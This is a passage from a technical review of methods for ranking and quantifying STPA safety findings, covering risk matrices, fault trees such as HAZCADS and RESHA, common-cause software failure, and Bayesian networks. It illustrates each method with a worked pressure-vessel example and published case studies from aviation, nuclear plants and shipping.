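Screening the actions early is risky for a similar reason. An action that could kill people scores only 5 out of 125 if the danger develops slowly and the analyst feels well informed. A team that drops the action will never look for its causes, so it may never find out that the analyst was wrong. Berger therefore wants people who know the system well to be closely involved in deciding which actions to drop.

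### Ranking unsafe control actions for air taxis

El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed the most elaborate of these rankings in *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA*, while working with the UK Civil Aviation Authority on electric air taxis. They had 318 unsafe control actions to rank, by controllers from the regulator to the pilot.

One axis of the matrix is the severity of the loss multiplied by the controller's influence. Representatives of the regulator, the air traffic service, an operator and a company that runs landing sites agreed on a severity ranking of twenty kinds of loss, from 1 for slightly degrading a mission to 20 for killing everyone. Influence depends on the controller's height in the control structure and ranges from 1 for the pilot to 6 for the regulator.

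The other axis comes from experts, who score each action from 1 to 3 for operational disruption, criticality, difficulty of detection and effect on other organisations. They also give it a separate score of 1 if existing regulations leave it unmitigated and it is likely to happen, and 0 otherwise. The researchers put the scores on a common scale, add them up and rank the actions. They then recalculate the ranking 1,000 times, each time changing every score at random by up to 10%. Each action's final figure combines its average rank with how much its rank varied. In the resulting five-by-five matrix, 110 of the 318 actions had high priority.

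The influence points can outweigh a large difference in severity. A pilot who requests a landing too late, in poor visibility near a busy aerodrome, could kill everyone on board, and gets a severity of 20 times an influence of 1, or 20. A regulator who approves a scheduled flight a few weeks late gets 4 × 6 = 24. The experts' scores separate these two in the final matrix, but this means the experts are correcting the formula. El Badaoui and colleagues suggest that future work could measure the influence of individual commands instead of whole controllers.

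They also claim that the simulation makes expert judgment less subjective, which is doubtful. Two experts who ranked the same actions disagreed about the order of two of them. Changing an expert's score from 2 to 3 is a change of 50%, so random changes of 10% are far too small to cover such disagreements. The simulation shows which rankings depend on small differences, but more runs shrink the statistical margin around each average rank without adding any information about air taxis.

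The matrix is scaled to the highest scores on the list, so "high priority" means high compared with the other findings. Removing the worst finding could therefore raise the priority of others that haven't changed. A relative ranking is acceptable for planning next month's work, but it doesn't show whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

### When an easy fix is also a frequent danger

Control strength measures how treatable a scenario is, which can differ greatly from how often it occurs. Suppose the vessel has a second scenario, in which an operator dealing with a site-wide emergency closes valve 2 too early. Only training helps prevent this error, which causes 0.00001 overpressures a year. The reporting flaw causes 0.001 a year until somebody changes the software. Ranking by control strength makes the operator's error the greater risk, even though the reporting flaw causes a hundred times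 as many overpressures.

Both rankings are useful if the team knows what each one is for. The reporting flaw is the obvious thing to fix first because it is frequent and curable, but a team that treats control strength as likelihood will put it at the bottom of the list. The distracted operator will remain a risk after the designers have done all they can, so it might justify changing the design of the whole plant.

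The two orders are more likely to agree when the controls are already in place and the scenarios arise equally often. Leveson's scale rates potential controls, which makes sense early in a project, when the designers can still choose them. Once the vessel is running, a correction that nobody has installed should not count. Gregorian and Yoo likewise insist that the final scores must reflect the measures a project has applied. Even then, a ranking by control strength does not account for how often the pressure surges.

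An analyst who uses the scale should therefore label the axis "control strength". Gregorian and Yoo would prefer to keep it as a separate measure, and they match it to probability levels only because some organisations insist on using probability. That matching is the least defensible part of their system, because a manager who reads "improbable" will take it as a prediction about accidents, although the assessor got the rating only by adding 3, 2 and 1.

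Nobody seems to have tested either kind of ranking against what later happened. Leveson wrote in 2019 that she knew of no scientific evaluation of the risk matrix's accuracy or reliability. El Badaoui and colleagues report that the people on their project found the ranking helpful for communication and early decisions, and call for more trials on real cases. Neither they nor Gregorian and Yoo compare their rankings with accidents or near misses. A fleet operator could do this by ranking the findings for a system already in service and then checking which of them appear in several years of incident reports.

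Until someone does, teams have good reason to rank by severity alone whenever that produces a list they can handle. This is often possible early in a design, when changes are cheap and the team can deal with every finding that could kill someone. El Badaoui and colleagues describe ten of their unsafe control actions in detail. They linked six to deaths and four only to lost business, delays or unhappy customers, so severity alone separates the two groups.

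But severity depends on linking each finding to the right loss. In one of those four, the landing site gives boarding passengers no safety instructions. The researchers linked it only to customer satisfaction and business goals, so it scored 7 out of 20, but a passenger who doesn't know the safety procedures could get hurt.

Severity alone is not enough to rank findings when too many lead to the same loss, as on the vessel. The owner can then look for measures that deal with several findings at once. For example, a pressure alarm would help both an operator who opens valve 2 too late and one who trusts a false message. If the budget still doesn't cover everything, the owner needs to estimate how often scenarios occur, but only for the few that remain.

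## Adding unsafe control actions to a fault tree

A risk matrix rates findings one at a time, so it can't show that the vessel's false message matters only when valve 1 has also stuck. A fault tree can, because it records which events have to happen together. An analyst who adds STPA findings to the tree as events can use its logic to rank them without estimating how likely any design flaw is.

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, worked with EPRI to develop HAZCADS (Hazards and Consequences Analysis for Digital Systems), a method for adding unsafe control actions to fault trees for nuclear plants. It was originally designed for cyber security. STPA is useful there because an attacker who takes over a controller can make it give the commands that an STPA lists as unsafe. The same analysis works when a design flaw causes those commands.

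### From control actions to cut sets

Williams and Clark, in *Addressing Cyber Hazards in Nuclear Power Plants with Systems Theoretic-Informed Fault Trees*, divide the work into six activities:

1. Collect the plant's drawings, including those of its digital network.
2. Define the losses and hazards, and draw the control structure.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions of the digital controllers.
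4. Build an ordinary fault tree for the hazard, or take one from the plant's existing risk assessment.
5. Insert the unsafe control actions into the tree, solve it, and work out how important each component is.
6. Decide how effective the controls on each digital component need to be.

In the fifth activity, the analyst adds each unsafe control action to the fault tree, under the part for the equipment it affects. If the tree has a gate for "valve fails open", the analyst adds events such as "the controller sends an open signal when none is needed" and "the controller does not send a close signal when one is needed". In fault tree notation these are undeveloped events, meaning that nobody has yet traced their causes. The analyst can leave the rest of the tree unchanged. *Hazard and Consequence Analysis for Digital Systems* (McCrory, 2018) describes adding the new events to a plant's existing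 risk model in this way.

Solving the tree means finding its cut sets, the combinations of events that are sufficient to cause the top event. The analyst sorts these into three types. Some contain only physical failures and were in the original tree. Others combine a physical failure with an unsafe control action. The rest contain only unsafe control actions, so the hazard can occur while all the hardware is working.

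*Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis in Nuclear Power* (Williams and Clark, 2019) uses the example of a made-up but realistic system that feeds water to a plant's steam generators. The ordinary fault tree had 36 cut sets. Adding the unsafe control actions raised the total to 256, with 36 physical, 120 mixed and 100 purely digital. Eight of the system's 18 digital components appeared in none of the cut sets, so engineers worried about losing feedwater could concentrate on the other ten.

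The number of cut sets depends partly on how finely the analyst divides up the control actions, just as splitting a scenario changes its place in a risk matrix. The growth from 36 to 256 therefore doesn't mean that the system is seven times as dangerous as previously thought. The contents of the cut sets are more informative than their number. On a small water-circulation rig at Sandia, Williams and Clark found that either of two components, an operator's display computer and a network switch, could drain a tank without any other component going wrong. Most of the other routes to that hazard needed something to go wrong in at least two places.

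### The pressure vessel's four cut sets

The vessel's tree is small enough to solve by hand. The top event, overpressure, occurs if there is a demand for relief and valves 1 and 2 both stay shut. Valve 1 stays shut if it sticks or if the software withholds the command to open it. Valve 2 stays shut if it sticks or if the operator, believing a false message, never tries to open it. Pairing each cause for valve 1 with each cause for valve 2 gives four cut sets, each of which also includes a demand for relief.

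| Cut set | Type | Overpressures a year if its unsafe control actions always occur |
|---|---|---|
| Valve 1 sticks, valve 2 sticks | Physical | 0.00001 |
| Valve 1 sticks, operator trusts a false message | Mixed | 0.001 |
| Software withholds the command, valve 2 sticks | Mixed | 0.001 |
| Software withholds the command, operator trusts a false message | Digital | 0.1 |

The operator's inaction counts as digital here because the software causes it. The unsafe control action in the STPA was leaving valve 2 shut *when the pressure is too high and valve 1 is shut*. The tree has to express that context through its AND gates. If an analyst put the event directly under "overpressure", the tree would show it as enough to cause an explosion by itself.

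### Setting a flaw to true and then to false

Once the events are in the tree, an analyst can measure how much each one matters by setting it to true and then to false. The vessel has 0.00001 overpressures a year if the false message never occurs and 0.001 if it always does, the same two frequencies as before. The analyst can calculate this hundredfold difference from the demand rate and the valves' failure rates alone, without estimating how likely the flaw is.

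The difference between the two results, 0.00099 a year, is the Birnbaum importance of the event. *HAZCADS* (Clark and Williams, 2019) pairs it with another standard measure, Fussell-Vesely importance, which is roughly the share of the total risk that comes from cut sets containing the event. Fussell-Vesely importance needs more care because it depends on the event's own probability. The cut set that combines the false message with the stuck valve supplies about 91% of the overpressures if the false message has a probability of 0.1, but about 9% if that probability is 0.001.

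Fault tree software usually expects a value for every event, and Williams and Clark suggest entering 1 for each unsafe control action so that the program can sort the cut sets. With those placeholders, the vessel's tree gives 0.1 overpressures a year, and a plant's tree would give an equally alarming figure. These figures can mislead readers because they are not estimates of risk. Williams and Clark describe the method as qualitative, and its output is best read as showing how bad it would be if the unsafe control actions happened.

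Because of this, the ranking ignores how often an unsafe control action occurs. In the previous section's example, a distracted operator who closes valve 2 too early causes a hundredth as many overpressures as the reporting flaw. Setting the operator's error to true disables valve 2, just as the flaw does, so both get the same importance. An analyst deciding which to repair first would need some idea of how likely each is.

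Setting events to true one at a time can also miss the effect of a combination. A withheld command and the false message each raise the frequency of vessel overpressure a hundredfold, but together they raise it ten thousandfold, because every demand then ends in overpressure. The same program controls both, so one mistake in it could cause both. It therefore makes sense to set all of a component's events to true together, as well as testing them separately.

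### How strong the controls have to be

The increase in risk can then become a target. NEI's proposal, described earlier, sets its risk reduction objectives in this way for a whole plant. For the vessel, suppose the owner will accept 0.0001 overpressures a year. The analyst assumes the reporting flaw is there and asks what fraction *f* of the false messages can get past the controls:

f × 0.001 + (1 − f) × 0.00001 ≤ 0.0001

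The probability that the controls fail to stop a false message can be at most about 0.09, so they have to stop at least ten in eleven. An alarm and training that together catch half of the false messages would leave about 0.0005 overpressures a year, which is too many. A position sensor that fails on one demand in a hundred would reduce that to 0.00002.

The target doesn't depend on how likely the flaw is, so nobody can relax it by arguing that a competent programmer would never write such a rule. That removes one of Leveson's main worries about numbers. However, a project may spend as much guarding against a flaw that is almost certainly absent as against one that is almost certainly present.

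Some controls are also harder to check against the target than others. The owner can test a sensor and count its failures, but nobody knows what fraction of bad reporting rules an extra requirements review would catch. HAZCADS ends with a "target control method effectiveness score" for each part of the control system. A score can rank a sensor above a training course, but it doesn't show that the sensor stops ten out of every eleven false messages. Rushby found the same gap between software levels and failure rates in aviation.

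### When redundant channels share a flaw

Analysts who put probabilities into the tree usually multiply the probabilities of the events below each AND gate, which is correct only if those events are independent. Failures of two valves from different makers may be nearly independent, but failures of two copies of the same program are not, because a demand that makes one copy fail will usually make the other fail too.

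For example, a shutdown system might have two channels, each with a 0.001 chance of a hardware failure on a demand. Both run the same software, which has a flaw that one demand in 10,000 triggers, so each channel fails on about 0.0011 of demands. Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities as if they were independent gives 0.0000012, or about one system failure in 800,000 demands. But the flaw defeats both channels together, so the system fails on about 0.000101 of demands, roughly 80 times as often.

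A fault tree can get this right if the flaw is one event that appears under both channels. Call the hardware failures A and B and the shared flaw S. The system fails when

(A or S) and (B or S) = S or (A and B)

S appears as a cut set by itself. But an analyst who does the STPA channel by channel may enter "channel 1 sends no trip signal" and "channel 2 sends no trip signal" as separate events. The tree then doesn't show that they have the same cause, so the program multiplies their probabilities.

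Naming the shared cause in this way is called explicit modelling. The analyst has to know the cause and what couples it to several components, such as identical code or a common maintenance procedure. STPA findings are well suited to explicit modelling because they describe causes. The alternative is an implicit model, which allows for shared causes that nobody has listed. The most common implicit model is the beta-factor method, in which the analyst assumes that some fraction β of each component's failures disable all the redundant components at once. If a component fails with probability p, the chance that a shared cause disables all the redundant components is βp, however many there are.

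Engineers can estimate β for hardware from records of components that failed together, but comparable records for software are poor. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026) reviewed US operating experience in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* and found 636 probable digital failures in an industry database covering 1997 to 2023. Software played a part in 178 of them, but the cause was unknown in 109 of those. The records also don't consistently include how many devices were in use or how often they were called on to operate. Liu and colleagues conclude that the data can help engineers decide which failures to include in a risk model, but don't yet support routine estimates of digital reliability.

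Liu and colleagues also separate two problems that are both called common-cause failure. An internal common-cause failure occurs when redundant processors all fail to do the same job. An external one occurs when a digital fault affects several pieces of equipment or an operator's actions, and they would usually write it into the logic of the risk model instead of accounting for it with a factor such as β. The vessel's reporting rule is external because it leads the operator to ignore valve 2 when valve 1 is stuck. Failure records for pairs of valves would not have revealed this dependence.

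### RESHA and a reactor with four divisions

Idaho National Laboratory developed a method called RESHA to address shared flaws. Bao, Shorthill and Zhang (2020) describe it in *Redundancy-guided System-theoretic Hazard and Reliability Analysis of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*. They use the combined tree from HAZCADS but argue that in an ordinary STPA the analyst considers redundancy too late, when already looking for causes. In RESHA, the analyst draws the control structure in layers that follow the redundancy, from whole divisions down to individual processors. The analyst then adds the unsafe control actions to a hardware fault tree, looks for duplicates in equivalent positions, and gives each group of duplicates a shared event.

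Bao and colleagues tried this on a digital system for shutting down a reactor. The system has four divisions that do the same job, and they assumed that components with the same function run the same software. They found 13 events that could each stop the main protection system from working, leaving aside its backups. All 13 were common-cause failures, five in hardware and eight in software. In one, the processors that compare sensor readings with the safety limits all fail to order a shutdown. When the separate backup system and the manual controls were included, it took a combination of at least four events to prevent a shutdown.

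That result is a good argument for having a different kind of backup, and the analysts needed no probabilities to reach it. But it depends on which shared causes they put in the tree. They included common failures within one division and across all four, so a mistaken requirement that affected both the main system and its backup would probably not appear in the tree.

### A software failure probability from human error

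Bao and colleagues developed a companion method, BAHAMAS, to estimate the probabilities of these events for software with little operating history. They assume that software fails because somebody made a mistake while developing it. Nuclear engineers already have techniques for estimating how often people make mistakes, and they mostly apply them to plant operators. BAHAMAS applies one such technique to the people who write requirements and code, and combines the results in a Bayesian network, which is the subject of the next section.

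The case study concerns the processors that compare readings with limits, and the failure in which they don't order a shutdown. It goes as follows:

1. The analysts estimate a probability of 0.000304 for a human error in the software requirements and 0.00228 for one in the development work that follows.
2. The network combines such errors across the processor's parts. For typical safety software, the probability that a fault is present comes to 0.0103.
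3. Operating records for nuclear safety software show no failures in 4,457 demands. Combining this with a prior belief that peaks at 0.0001 gives an average failure probability of 0.000204 per demand.
4. Dividing 0.000204 by 0.0103 gives 0.0198, which serves as the chance that faulty software fails on a given demand.
5. For the particular processor, the network gives a 0.00943 probability of a fault. Multiplying by 0.0198 gives a failure probability of 0.000187.
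6. With β set at 0.05, the probability that all the processors fail together is about 0.0000093.

This has the same form as Rushby's formula for software that may be imperfect. But the human error estimates affect the result much less than they seem to, because the calculation divides by them in step 4 and multiplies by them in step 5. Only their ratio affects the answer, so if every estimate were ten times too high, the final figure would hardly change.

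That is partly a strength, because a technique designed for plant operators only has to show how much better or worse one software development process is than another. It doesn't have to give accurate absolute error rates for programmers. In this case study, however, Bao and colleagues had no specific software to examine and assumed the same development process for both. The ratio is 0.92, and the result is essentially the operating record with a small adjustment. A flat prior and the same 4,457 demands would give 0.00022.

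The choice of β matters far more. Bao and colleagues list published values for safety systems that range from 0.001 with good engineering to 0.25 with poor engineering. Across that range, the probability of losing all the processors varies from 0.0000002 to 0.00005, a factor of 250. Even 0.25 may be too low for this case, because the analysts assumed that the processors run identical software. If a flaw makes one of them fail to respond to a dangerous reading, the others should fail too, unless small differences in their sensors or timing prevent this. With β at 1, the probability would be 0.000187, twenty times the published figure.

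Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their beta-factor calculation treats common-cause failure as all or nothing. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (Bao, Shorthill and colleagues, 2022) presents a later version of the framework that includes a modified beta-factor method for software. This version also adds ORCAS for software with plenty of test data and keeps BAHAMAS for software without it. The report describes its analyses as demonstrations based on "very limited design information and testing data", not as evaluations of real systems. Slides from Idaho National Laboratory (2024) still present RESHA, BAHAMAS and ORCAS as the core of the framework.

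A generic software failure probability such as 0.000187 can also hide a flaw that STPA has found. It applies when the analyst knows only how the software was developed, so it can stand in for undiscovered faults but should never replace what the analyst knows about a particular fault. If someone enters it as the probability of the vessel's false message, the mixed cut set contributes 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.000187, or about 0.0000002 overpressures a year, and the flaw seems not to matter. But if the analyst has read the code and found the reporting rule, the right value is 1, and the cut set contributes 0.001 overpressures a year.

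In *A Novel Method for Safety Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), Bolbot and colleagues present a comparable method from shipping. They combine STPA with event sequences and a fault tree, then use failure rates to calculate how often the top event occurs and which components matter most. They applied the method to a scrubber, which removes sulphur from a ship's exhaust, and compared designs with different monitoring and diagnostic functions. Comparing designs is a sensible use for such a tree, because an error in a rate that all the designs share will often affect them similarly. But if the designs differ in their software, the comparison depends on the software's failure rates, and the analyst has to ask where those came from.

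### What a yes-or-no event leaves out

Leveson objects that a fault tree contains only failures, so it misses accidents in which everything works as designed. The hybrids overcome much of this objection, because an event in a fault tree doesn't have to be a breakdown. Williams and Clark deliberately add control actions that are unsafe although no component has failed. In one of their examples, a controller shuts a reactor down whenever the pressure passes a limit. The pressure is supposed to pass that limit during start-up, so the controller keeps overriding the operators while working as programmed. An analyst can add "controller orders shutdown during start-up" to a tree as easily as "pump breaks".

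However, STPA found that event, and the tree only shows what it combines with. Clark and Williams report that in exercises on real plant systems with known problems, HAZCADS had always uncovered the root cause, along with many other possible failures. That is encouraging, but the claim comes from the method's developers, on a slide headed "Sales Pitch". It is also evidence about finding flaws, and little evidence about whether the importance ranking puts them in the right order.

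Reducing a feedback loop to an event that either happens or doesn't loses much of the detail. On the vessel, an operator who trusts the false message at first may grow suspicious of the pressure gauge after a few minutes and open valve 2. Whether this prevents an explosion depends on how fast the pressure climbs. The tree has one event for all of this, "operator leaves valve 2 shut", and the analyst has to decide beforehand whether opening the valve late counts as that event. RESHA has a separate event for a command that comes too late, but that event is also either true or false and doesn't specify how late is too late.

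An analyst could simulate the vessel many times and enter in the tree the fraction of runs in which the operator acts in time. The tree would then include the result of the feedback loop but not the reasons for it. If the owner later fits a faster pump, the fraction will be wrong, and the tree won't show it. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work for the US regulator which found that timing and sequence may require dynamic methods, which follow the system's state over time instead of reducing it to a fixed set of events.

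The tree can also omit the causes of an unsafe control action. Clark and Williams note that EPRI moves the last step of STPA, the search for loss scenarios, into separate methods because the search greatly expands the analysis. The tree then contains "operator leaves valve 2 shut" but not the reporting rule that led to it. An engineer needs to know about the rule to fix it, and an analyst needs to know about it to check whether the same mistake affects other events in the tree.

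Some findings don't fit in the tree because a fault tree has only one top event. Bao and colleagues chose a failure to shut down as theirs, so they had to leave out the control actions that shut the reactor down needlessly. Likewise, if valve 2 vents hot gas towards a walkway, opening it at the wrong moment could injure someone without any overpressure, so that finding has no place in the vessel's tree. The analyst has to build another tree for it or keep it on the original STPA list, where it is easy to overlook once everyone is working from the cut sets.

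## Quantifying loss scenarios with a Bayesian network

A fault tree works best when each cause either produces the next event or doesn't. Many causes in an STPA only change how likely the next event is. For example, a badly laid-out panel makes the vessel's operator more likely to misread the pressure, but some operators will still read it correctly. A Bayesian network can represent these partial influences, and an analyst can update it when a test result or an accident report comes in.

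### From a list of findings to a graph

An STPA already traces causes through to losses, so it provides much of the graph. In the usual translation, each causal factor becomes a node with an arrow to every unsafe control action it could cause. The unsafe control actions have arrows to the hazards, and the hazards have arrows to the losses. Each arrow runs from a parent node to a child node. In *Towards system-theoretic risk assessment for future ships*, Chaal, BahooToroody and colleagues (2022) add a layer of safety measures as parents of the causal scenarios. The analyst can then switch a measure on and see how the probability of the hazard changes.

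A node without parents needs a probability of its own. Every other node needs a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states. On the vessel, a false message about valve 1 has two parents:

| Reporting flaw present? | Valve 1 stuck? | Probability of a false message |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 |
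| No | No | 0 |

This table is easy to fill in, but the one for the operator's response takes more judgment.

A node's table grows quickly as parents are added. Ten yes-or-no parents give it 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows, and parents with more states give it even more. In *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships*, Utne, Rokseth and colleagues designed a network that an unmanned ship could consult while sailing. One node represents how well the ship predicts what a nearby obstacle will do. The six factors they list for it, such as the type of obstacle and the density of traffic, have 6 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 972 combinations of states. Two more parents with three states each bring the table to 8,748 rows, too many for any panel of experts to fill in carefully.

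One shortcut, the noisy-OR, needs only one number for each parent, the chance that it would produce the effect on its own. Suppose a false message alone keeps valve 2 shut half the time, and a distracting emergency alone does so one time in ten. With both present, the probability that the valve stays shut is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. The shortcut assumes that the causes act independently, though a distracted operator is presumably more likely to trust a false message.

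Chaal and colleagues use plain OR gates, in which any one parent is certain to produce the effect. This is correct only if each parent is enough by itself. The vessel's reporting flaw, for example, has no effect until valve 1 sticks. An analyst who connected "flaw present" to "overpressure" through OR gates would get a probability of overpressure of at least 0.1, the probability of the flaw, when the expected frequency is only about 0.0001 a year. The context in an unsafe control action therefore matters as much in a network as in a fault tree, and it needs its own nodes.

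### A test that finds nothing

The vessel's network needs nodes for the reporting flaw, each valve sticking, the false message, the operator leaving valve 2 shut, and overpressure during a demand for relief. Suppose the analyst initially gives the flaw a probability of 0.1, then adds a node for a software test, with the flaw as its only parent. The test detects the flaw 80% of the time if the flaw is present, and gives no false positives.

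The test finds nothing. There are two ways this could have happened:

- The flaw is there and the test missed it: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.
- The flaw isn't there: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

The belief in the flaw is now 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.9), or about 0.022. With the same two frequencies as before, the expected number of overpressures falls from 0.00011 a year to

0.022 × 0.001 + 0.978 × 0.00001 = about 0.00003 a year

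Other starting beliefs and other tests give quite different answers. This table gives the expected number of overpressures per vessel in 100,000 years, after a test that finds nothing:

| Belief before the test | No test | Test catches 50% | Test catches 80% | Test catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 34 | 18 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The figure never drops below 1, because both valves can still stick on the same demand. How far above 1 it is depends on two judgments, the starting belief that the flaw exists and the power of the test to detect it. Analysts tend to argue about the first, but the second deserves as much scrutiny. A test rig that never simulates a stuck valve can't catch this flaw, however good it is at finding others. If the analyst is only half sure that the rig simulates a stuck valve, the chance of missing the flaw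 is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and a clean result reduces the belief that the flaw exists only to about 0.06.

Repeating the test can mislead for the same reason, because a rig that can't simulate a stuck valve will miss the flaw both times. A network that treats the two runs as independent would still lower the belief to 0.004 after two clean results. The analyst can allow for this by adding a node for "rig simulates a stuck valve", with arrows to both results. If the analyst is half sure that the rig does, the second clean run lowers the belief only from 0.063 to 0.055.

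An analyst can also use the same network to infer causes from effects. Suppose one vessel in the fleet is overpressured after the clean test. The flaw accounts for about 0.000022 of the expected 0.000032 overpressures a year, so the probability that it is present rises to 69%. Since every vessel runs the same software, the expected frequency on each of the others rises about 22-fold, to about 0.0007 a year. If the analyst had given each vessel a separate node for the flaw, the overpressure would not have changed the estimates for the other 99.

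### Where published networks got their numbers

Chaal and colleagues applied their method to the seawater cooling system of a ship with no crew on board. A software controller operates the pumps and valves, and people on shore supervise. The network has 37 nodes: three losses, one hazard (the flow of seawater falls below the safe limit), seven unsafe control actions, nine causal scenarios, 16 control measures and the overall level of risk.

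The failure rates for conventional equipment came from handbooks and earlier studies, and the estimates of the control measures' effects came from expert opinion and operating data. The study compared two packages of measures. One combined software testing during design, checks of the controller in service, an alarm, and a backup control module for the crew on shore. It reduced the probability of the hazard over a year from 0.33 to 0.18, while the other package reduced it only to 0.31.

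That ranking may be right, but the inputs support it only weakly. Chaal and colleagues give software errors a generic rate of one per 100,000 hours, or an 8.4% chance in a year. In one of these errors, the controller misinterprets a correct signal because of a design flaw. The delivered software either has such a flaw or doesn't, and if it does, the ship's exposure depends on how often the triggering signal arrives. The network has a node for the flaw, but its probability is a figure for software in general. The top-ranked package consists largely of measures against software errors, so its advantage depends heavily on that figure.

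The OR gates probably also make the hazard look too likely. In one unsafe control action, the controller doesn't start the standby pump when the pump in service has failed. A faulty sensor can cause this, but in the network a faulty sensor alone produces the hazard, even if the pump in service is working. Chaal and colleagues describe their loss probabilities as relatively high compared with those from traditional methods. They did not compare any of the network's outputs with actual events. A probability of 0.33 would be easy to check once such ships are sailing, because an operator with 30 of them should see about ten ships a year with a dangerously low flow.

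*Cause Analysis and Risk Assessment of Aviation Safety Accidents* (Sun, Wang and Yang, 2025) starts from a June 2012 incident in which a JetBlue Airbus A320 leaving Las Vegas developed a leak in one hydraulic system. The unit that transfers power between the aircraft's hydraulic systems then ran for too long and overheated, and a second system lost pressure. The flaps stopped working, but the crew landed safely. Sun and colleagues used STPA to find 12 causal scenarios for one unsafe outcome, in which the pilot operates the flaps correctly but they don't move, and the crew gets a warning.

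The network has 22 nodes: the outcome, the 12 scenarios and nine components whose failure rates come from earlier publications. It gives a frequency for the outcome of 0.0000208 per flight hour, which is just the sum of the nine failure rates. All 12 scenarios begin with a failure, so the network omits causes in which every part works as designed. It also has no node for the airline's decision to fly with one flap control channel already out of action, which the rules allowed.

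Sun and colleagues checked their answer against a Markov model, which describes a system moving between working and failed states, and the two agreed almost exactly. This confirms the arithmetic but isn't evidence that flaps fail that often, because both models describe the same component failures. A count of flap failures across the A320 fleet would be a much better test of the failure rate.

Utne and colleagues built a network of 26 nodes showing what could lead an unmanned ship to choose a route too close to an obstacle. They left the probabilities, the sensitivity analysis and the validation for later. An analyst might still want such a graph before having any data, because it shows which problems share a cause. In this network, a single weather node is linked to four problems, since bad weather makes the ship's estimate of its position less precise, makes other vessels harder to track,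 leaves fewer safe routes and makes a sharp turn harder to follow. An analyst who estimated the four probabilities separately and multiplied them would miss that one storm makes all four problems more likely.

Once a network has numbers, sensitivity analysis can show which of them matter most. Doubling the probability of the flaw raises the vessel's expected frequency by 68% after the clean test, compared with 91% before it. Doubling valve 2's failure probability raises it by 31%, up from 8%, so buying a better valve 2 makes more sense than it did before the test. The results can also reflect the network's structure more than the system it models. Chaal and colleagues found that nearly every causal scenario had a crucial effect on the hazard, and they attributed this to the OR gates.

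None of this supplies missing data. An analyst can learn from a sensitivity analysis that the power of a test is the number most worth knowing, but somebody still has to measure it by planting known flaws in the software and counting how many the test catches.

### Inputs from experts who aren't sure

Some systems, such as hydrogen-electric aircraft engines, are too new to have failure records, so analysts rely on expert judgment. Besides the elicitation methods described earlier, analysts can also use two mathematical techniques to handle experts' vague or incomplete answers.

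Fuzzy set theory replaces a single rating with a range that has blurred edges. If an expert calls a problem "fairly likely", the analyst might represent this as a range in which values from 0.5 to 0.6 fit fully and values slightly above or below fit partly. *A System-Theoretic Fuzzy Analysis (STheFA) for systemic safety assessment* (Nakhal, Patriarca and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to rank control actions at a natural gas metering station. It combines the experts' fuzzy ratings into one priority number for each control action. This number is not a probability. Other researchers feed fuzzy ratings into Bayesian networks.

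Nakhal and colleagues weight each expert partly by credentials and partly by agreement with the others, which calls for some caution because it can discount a dissenter who is right. Suppose three equally qualified experts rate the reporting flaw 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The simple average is 0.37. If credentials and agreement count equally, the dissenter's weight falls from 33% to 24%, and the result is 0.29. This adjustment helps if the dissenter misunderstood the question, but it moves the result in the wrong direction if the dissenter is the only one who has read the code.

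Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, lets an expert leave some belief uncommitted. One expert might assign 0.3 to "flaw present", 0.5 to "flaw absent" and 0.2 to "don't know", and another 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. To combine them, the analyst multiplies each of the first expert's beliefs by each of the second's, discards the products of contradictory pairs, and scales up the rest so that they add to 1. This gives 0.18 for "present", 0.74 for "absent" and 0.08 still uncommitted. The probability of the flaw is then between 0.18 and 0.26. An ordinary Bayesian network needs a single value, so the analyst might split the uncommitted belief evenly and enter 0.22.

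Keeping "don't know" separate is useful, but the rule treats the experts as independent sources of evidence. If two experts each assign 0.1 to "present" and 0.9 to "absent", the combined belief in the flaw is 0.012. With five such experts it is about 0.00002. But if all five relied on the same assurance from the supplier, they have only one piece of evidence among them, and 0.1 is a much better answer.

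The rule also gives strange results when experts disagree. Suppose one is 99% sure that a fault is in the sensor, another is 99% sure that it is in the valve, and both assign the remaining 1% to the software. The software is the only cause both consider possible, so the rule assigns it 100%. Later versions divide the conflicting belief among the competing claims instead of discarding it.

Analysts sometimes ask experts to rate how possible an event seems on a scale from 0 to 1, then convert the rating to a probability. One widely used formula, by Takehisa Onisawa, turns a rating of 0.5 into 0.005, a rating of 0.2 into 0.0002 and a rating of 0.1 into 0.00002. A small change in the rating near the bottom of the scale therefore changes the probability more than tenfold, and most of the result's apparent precision comes from the formula rather than the experts.

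### Control loops in a graph without loops

The arrows in a Bayesian network cannot form a loop, but those in a control structure usually do. The vessel's operator opens valve 2, the valve lowers the pressure, the gauge shows the lower pressure, and the operator uses that reading to decide what to do next. To draw this as a Bayesian network, the analyst has to cut the loop somewhere, and a natural place is the feedback, which contains the vessel's flaw identified with STPA. Chaal and colleagues use the control structure for the STPA but leave it out of the network.

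With the loop cut, the operator makes one decision, which is either right or wrong. A time-sliced, or dynamic, Bayesian network restores some of what the cut removed. It has a copy of each node for every time step, such as a minute, and arrows run from one step to the next. The pressure in the first minute affects the reading in the second, which affects what the operator does in the third. No arrow runs backwards in time, so there is no cycle.

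Suppose the vessel's pressure takes five minutes to pass the safe limit after valve 1 sticks. The operator believes the false message at first, but has a 20% chance each minute of noticing that the pressure is still rising. The chance of not noticing in time is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so a vessel with the flaw has about 0.00033 overpressures a year instead of 0.001. If the owner fits a faster pump that leaves only two minutes, the chance of not noticing rises to 0.64 and the frequency to about 0.00064 a year.

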